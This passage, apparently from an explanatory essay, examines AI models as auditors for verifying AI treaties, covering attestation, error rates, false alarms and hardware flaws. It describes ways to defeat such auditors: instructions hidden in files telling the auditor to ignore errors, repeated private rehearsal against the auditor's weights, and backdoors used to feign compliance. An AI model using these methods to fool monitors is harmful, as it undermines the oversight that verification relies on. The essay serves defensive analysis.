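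A late discovery can't undo a dangerous training run, though. Each new examination also releases a little more information and creates another chance of a false alarm. A newer model might also interpret the rule differently. If the 2026 auditor accepted a project as medical research and the 2028 auditor calls it weapons work, the prover could fairly object that it relied on the first verdict. An agreement could let the later auditor trigger an investigation, but require it to identify evidence the earlier one missed before anyone declares a violation.

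### An attested verdict and a correct one

An AI auditor's verdict can be written as

v = A(θ, p, d, r)

where θ is the model's weights, p is its instructions, d is the committed data, and r is the random numbers it uses to choose its words. Once these are fixed and the arithmetic is reproducible, A always gives the same verdict. The audit is therefore a fixed test in the strict sense, since every step follows from things settled before the auditor saw the evidence. It is also an exercise of judgment, since the auditor interprets vague terms and chooses its own line of inquiry.

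The auditor's judgment comes from the model's training and from the people who selected the model and wrote its instructions. Negotiators can debate a checklist line by line, but nobody can tell from a model's billions of weights how it will interpret "endanger", so negotiators have to test the model to find out.

Sealed hardware can attest which model ran, what instructions and data it was given, and what answer it produced. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle establish the same facts, but it would take many times as much computation as the audit itself. Neither method makes a wrong answer less likely. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that "attestation proves code identity, not benignity".

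In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used sealed hardware to attest that a guardrail, a program that screens an AI agent's answers, had run. They tested both the attestation and the guardrail's accuracy. They tampered with the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed attestation 100 times and the agent's answer 100 times, and the verification step caught every case. But the guardrail that screened for unsafe content recognised only 54% of it, and 41% of its warnings were wrong. The attestation could be valid even when the guardrail's verdict was wrong. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise such an attestation as proof of safety.

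The problem is smaller for a fixed benchmark. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks in sealed hardware. A score is correct by definition if the agreed program ran properly on the agreed model, though people may still disagree about what the score means.

The parties can estimate an AI auditor's error rate by planting violations in test data. If the auditor finds all 60 randomly chosen violations, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of violations of that kind. But a cheater will look for a kind that nobody planted. AI investigators' success at finding hidden objectives has also depended heavily on how researchers trained the target model.

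### Objections and replies

A prover can hide instructions in its files to manipulate the auditor, such as a comment telling it to ignore errors. Rowstron accepts that an auditor has to read such text to do its job, but he argues that the prover must insert it before the audit starts and then sign a record that includes it, which leaves lasting evidence of cheating. The verifier can also ask whether any file contains instructions aimed at the auditor.

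This reply is stronger for companies than for states. The verifier holds only fingerprints of the record, while the prover keeps the readable version. A court could order a company to hand that version over, but a treaty between rivals would need its own procedure for opening records after a suspicious audit. Having a later auditor examine the same files, as Cankaya proposes, would be less intrusive.

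False alarms can wear down trust. In Rowstron's trial, Gemini CLI rejected the auditor's negative verdict on cryptography in four projects. It said three of them contained no cryptography to assess. A verifier who receives only the word "false" can't tell such a mistake from a real violation. Cankaya warns that an agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every technical fault as cheating, but that cheating becomes safer if the prover can blame every alarm on a malfunction.

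He recommends testing the auditor before deployment to find its typical false alarms. The parties can also send alarms to people for review instead of attaching automatic penalties. If an auditor makes 10,000 checks a year and wrongly flags 0.5% of innocent cases, it raises about 50 false alarms. A second review that clears 90% of them would leave about five for diplomats to discuss. The prover can help because it holds the auditor's reasoning and can disclose the passage that caused the alarm.

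Scher and Thiergart suggest that rivals could jointly build an "evaluations bot" to run experiments on each other's models, if AI systems become sufficiently competent, trustworthy and hard to manipulate. But *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that a partner in such a project could insert a backdoor and use it to feign compliance. Inspecting the finished model might not reveal the backdoor.

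Each side could instead supply its own auditor, and data would pass only if both approved it. A backdoor in the prover's auditor would then not be enough to clear a violation. The limit on its answers would keep the verifier's auditor from leaking much, though it could still raise false alarms on purpose. If each auditor misses 20% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of innocent cases, and their errors are independent, using both would cut the misses to 4% but raise the false alarms to almost 10%. But Allen and colleagues point out that different AI models tend to fail in similar ways, and that text designed to defeat one often works on another.

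If the prover has the auditor's weights, it can practise fooling the auditor in private. Suppose each way of rewriting an incriminating document has a 1% chance of fooling the auditor. After 300 attempts, the prover has a 95% chance of finding at least one version that works, and it can submit only that one. This is a dilemma for Shumailov and colleagues, because full attestation in sealed hardware generally requires an open model, but an open model makes this kind of practice easy.

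The verifier could show the prover only the program around the model, which controls what the model can read and output. The verifier would commit to the model's weights before the audit but keep them secret. If the prover trusts the program's limits, it doesn't need to trust the model with its secrets. The prover could still rehearse against similar models, so the verifier should also choose its questions after the prover has committed to its files.

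**Flawed hardware.** In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's technologies for sealed computing and for establishing trust in a chip, according to an Intel report cited by Baker and colleagues. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the silicon after production. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of such hardware for AI agents, describes the hardware as a useful but partial defence. Most of the stronger evidence is about running a model rather than about an agent's memory or actions.

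Cankaya proposes having computers from three sources repeat the audit in a guarded room. The equipment might fit in three server racks, which guards can watch much more closely than a whole data centre. The three computers must run the same model with the same random numbers, or even uncompromised machines could produce different results. Comparing their results would therefore protect against a compromised machine but not against a mistake by the model, which all three would repeat.

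### Comparison with human auditors

Erasing an AI auditor's memory protects the prover, but memory is part of what makes human investigators effective. The nuclear inspectors in Iraq had a lead on the aluminium tubes because their agency had kept records from the 1990s. An AI auditor would need the relevant old records again at the start of each audit. Committed records make this possible if somebody knows which ones are relevant.

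AI auditors have a clear advantage in scale. Rowstron's 21 audits took between 20 and 85 minutes each, about 19 and a half hours in total, and an operator could have run them at the same time. Cankaya expects a treaty to require screening millions of computing jobs a day, which human auditors could not do. But copies of one model share the same blind spots, so a thousand copies can check more than one copy can but will tend to miss the same things. Some of Rowstron's audits also went over the suggested allowance of 40 questions, with one reaching 54, enough to reveal up to 108 bits.

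A human auditor who signs a false verdict can lose their job or go to prison. Nobody can punish a model, so responsibility has to fall on the people who chose it, tested it and wrote its instructions. An AI auditor can leave a more complete record than a person can, including every file it read and every answer it gave. That record is useful only if the agreement says when the prover must open it to the verifier.

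The largest difference from human inspection is access to people and places. Rowstron's auditor can read only the files the prover supplies. It can't climb a water tower and see trucks leaving by the back gate, as inspectors did in Iraq, or notice that an engineer is frightened. It also can't search for undeclared data centres. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be critical if governments need verification soon. An AI auditor could compare a whistleblower's account with millions of committed records, but a person would probably have to win the whistleblower's trust first.
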